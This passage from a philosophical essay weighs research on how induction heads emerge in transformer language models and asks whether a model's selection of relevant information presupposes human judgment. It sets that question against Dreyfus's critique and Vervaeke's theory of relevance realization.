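With longer contexts, the heads emerged after fewer updates, because each update contained more tokens and more repetitions. By contrast, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a minimal artificial task the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. These results need not conflict, since a longer context in a minimal task may only add more places to search. They also proved that the weights of a modified transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training, and found in experiments that three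 of these dimensions accounted for the induction head. This is unusually close to a complete account of how a selecting mechanism forms, although the task is very simple.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each sample of ordinary training text contributed to the induction heads of four small Pythia models. They then retrained the models with some samples removed or repeated. Removing the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the total, delayed the heads or weakened their growth, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had no such effect. In-context learning rose and fell with the heads, which supports the 2022 claim of a causal link between them, though the researchers accept that a hidden common cause remains possible.

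The influential samples included computer markup, mathematical typesetting, lists of coordinates and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". The heads kept developing when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the samples in the window, and the altered models eventually reached similar scores, so no small set of texts was essential.

Other results weaken the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that disabling the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in three of eight small models, but had weak or no significant effects in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the MLP layer at the same depth did at least comparable damage, although the comparison is somewhat uneven because an MLP layer is a far larger part of the network than a head. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found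 a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or names by meaning and helps with translation. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Training had thus produced at least two kinds of matching, only one of which the 2022 account described.

### Relevance in human writing

People wrote most of the text used to train a language model, and people already respond to what matters. Someone who answers a question with "World War II ended in 1945" has picked that date from everything they know, and training rewards the model for making the same choice. One could therefore object that gradient descent can work without judging relevance only because millions of writers have already judged it, so the explanation still presupposes a homunculus, in the data rather than in the network.

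The reply is that what tunes a mechanism is not a hidden part of it. Natural selection set how quickly activity in the cricket's neurons decays, but it isn't one of the parts that turn her towards a singing male. Likewise, the people who wrote a model's training text play no part in its computation once it is trained. If all those texts disappeared, its attention heads would still attend to the same words.

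This reply doesn't work for some networks. A network could store a million questions with their answers and return the stored answer when a question matches exactly. It wouldn't consult anyone either, and its operations would be simple. But a writer would have already selected what was relevant to each question, and the network would only have stored the result. A better test is whether the network correctly selects what is relevant in a text when nobody could have supplied that selection in advance.

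Chan and colleagues' test with new characters meets this standard, because they assigned the labels at random after training, and induction on random tokens meets it too. In the question about World War II, people supplied the association between the war and 1945, and an explanation can treat it as a stored fact. Whether they also supplied the selection depends on whether the model compares events with dates in general or has learned this question and its close variants. Testing the model on invented wars, with dates given earlier in the prompt, would help show which it does.

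Aoyama and colleagues generated their artificial text from a table of probabilities, so the repeated "Aczg" does not reflect anyone's sensitivity to relevance. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and Revsine, 2025) tested ordinary language models and Evo2, a model trained mostly to predict the next letter of DNA, on equivalent symbolic puzzles. Both kinds of model improved by about the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. A network can therefore learn to use its context from data that no human wrote.

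These results concern finding and continuing patterns. They do not show that a model trained on DNA could learn which facts matter to a traveller on the way to a library. A model that can pick out those facts probably learned to do so partly from the sense of relevance of the people who wrote its training text, because what counts as a good choice depends on what people want. An account of the network can include this without being circular, but it would be circular as an account of relevance in general, because it would explain the model's ability by appeal to the same ability in people, which it leaves unexplained.

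Dreyfus and Dreyfus raised a related difficulty about designers. A network has to treat new inputs of the same type alike, but they asked, "What counts as the same type?" If the network makes an unexpected association, one could say that it failed to generalise, or that it had been using another definition. The head that joins the parts of years up to 1986 is an example, because only our interest in years makes 1987 look like an exception.

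They add that designers build the network so that it can find only certain generalisations. They argue that it then shows the intelligence its designer built in for one context, but lacks the common sense to adapt to others. The failure of recurrent networks and one-layer transformers confirms that architecture limits what training can find. But allowing a key to depend on the previous token is a very general provision. It builds in nothing about aunts, wars or quizzes, and a two-layer model learns this dependence in training.

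The objection has more force when a new situation differs greatly from the training text. Dreyfus and Dreyfus considered networks that learn associations specified by a trainer and networks that learn from their own experience. They thought the second kind would have to share our needs and emotions, and have a similar body, to learn humanlike associations. A language model falls between the two, because it learns from the recorded experience of people who have these needs, emotions and bodies. It may acquire many of our generalisations this way, but reducing errors on existing text does not guarantee that it will generalise as we would where the text gives little guidance.

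### Relevance realization

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke treats the ability to find what matters as central to intelligence and calls it relevance realization. According to a listener's notes on *Ep. 31* of his lecture series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, he compares it to biological fitness. Fitness is a relation between an animal and its environment, rather than a property of the animal alone. Thick fur helps a bear in the Arctic but would harm it in a desert, so no list of traits defines fitness everywhere. On this view, a theory of relevance should look for the process that keeps adjusting a creature to its surroundings, rather than for a feature that all relevant things share. The body is part of this process because a living thing has to maintain itself.

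Much of this fits the account of training. The answer-selection head responds to marks that have little in common in the residual stream, and gradient descent adjusts a network without a definition of relevance. A speaker in the symposium talk *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization* describes a 2022 paper in which Vervaeke and colleagues combined his account with predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their input and correcting the errors. Training a language model also reduces prediction errors, but this does not show that brains and language models reduce them in the same way.

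In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, which Vervaeke co-wrote, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) reject the comparison with computation altogether. They argue that rules of inference are useful only once a problem is well defined, and that an organism must first find what is relevant in order to turn an ill-defined situation into such a problem. They attribute this ability to every organism, including bacteria, and trace it to the way living things produce and maintain themselves. In a talk on the same subject, Jaeger describes the process as "not amenable to algorithmic solutions" and concludes that cognition is not computational.

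This claim could mean that no single algorithm finds what is relevant in every possible situation. That may well be true, but organisms don't do this either, and as Samuels replies to the frame problem, a standard that no thinker meets cannot show that thinking is not computation. The claim could also mean that no algorithmic process can produce a system that usually picks out what is relevant across many situations. Language models are evidence against this stronger version. Gradient descent is an algorithm, and the trained network carries out a fixed series of calculations, yet it picks out what is relevant on many tasks that nobody specified separately.

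Jaeger and colleagues could reasonably answer that developers gave the model a well-defined problem, predicting the next token, and a measure of success. The model never had to determine what its problem was, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food dies whether or not anyone has set it a goal. If things can be relevant only to a being that keeps itself in existence, then nothing is relevant to a language model, however well it chooses between dates.

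That answer protects the claim by changing what needs explaining. It concerns why anything matters to a system, while the question about circuits is how a system comes to use one piece of information and ignore another as its task requires. Self-maintenance alone also does not show that the process is beyond computation. A bacterium can move towards food by changing direction less often when the concentration is rising, a rule that a simple program could follow. To show that no algorithm could do the rest, one would need to identify a step in selecting what is relevant that a calculation cannot reproduce, and pointing out that cells build themselves does not do that.
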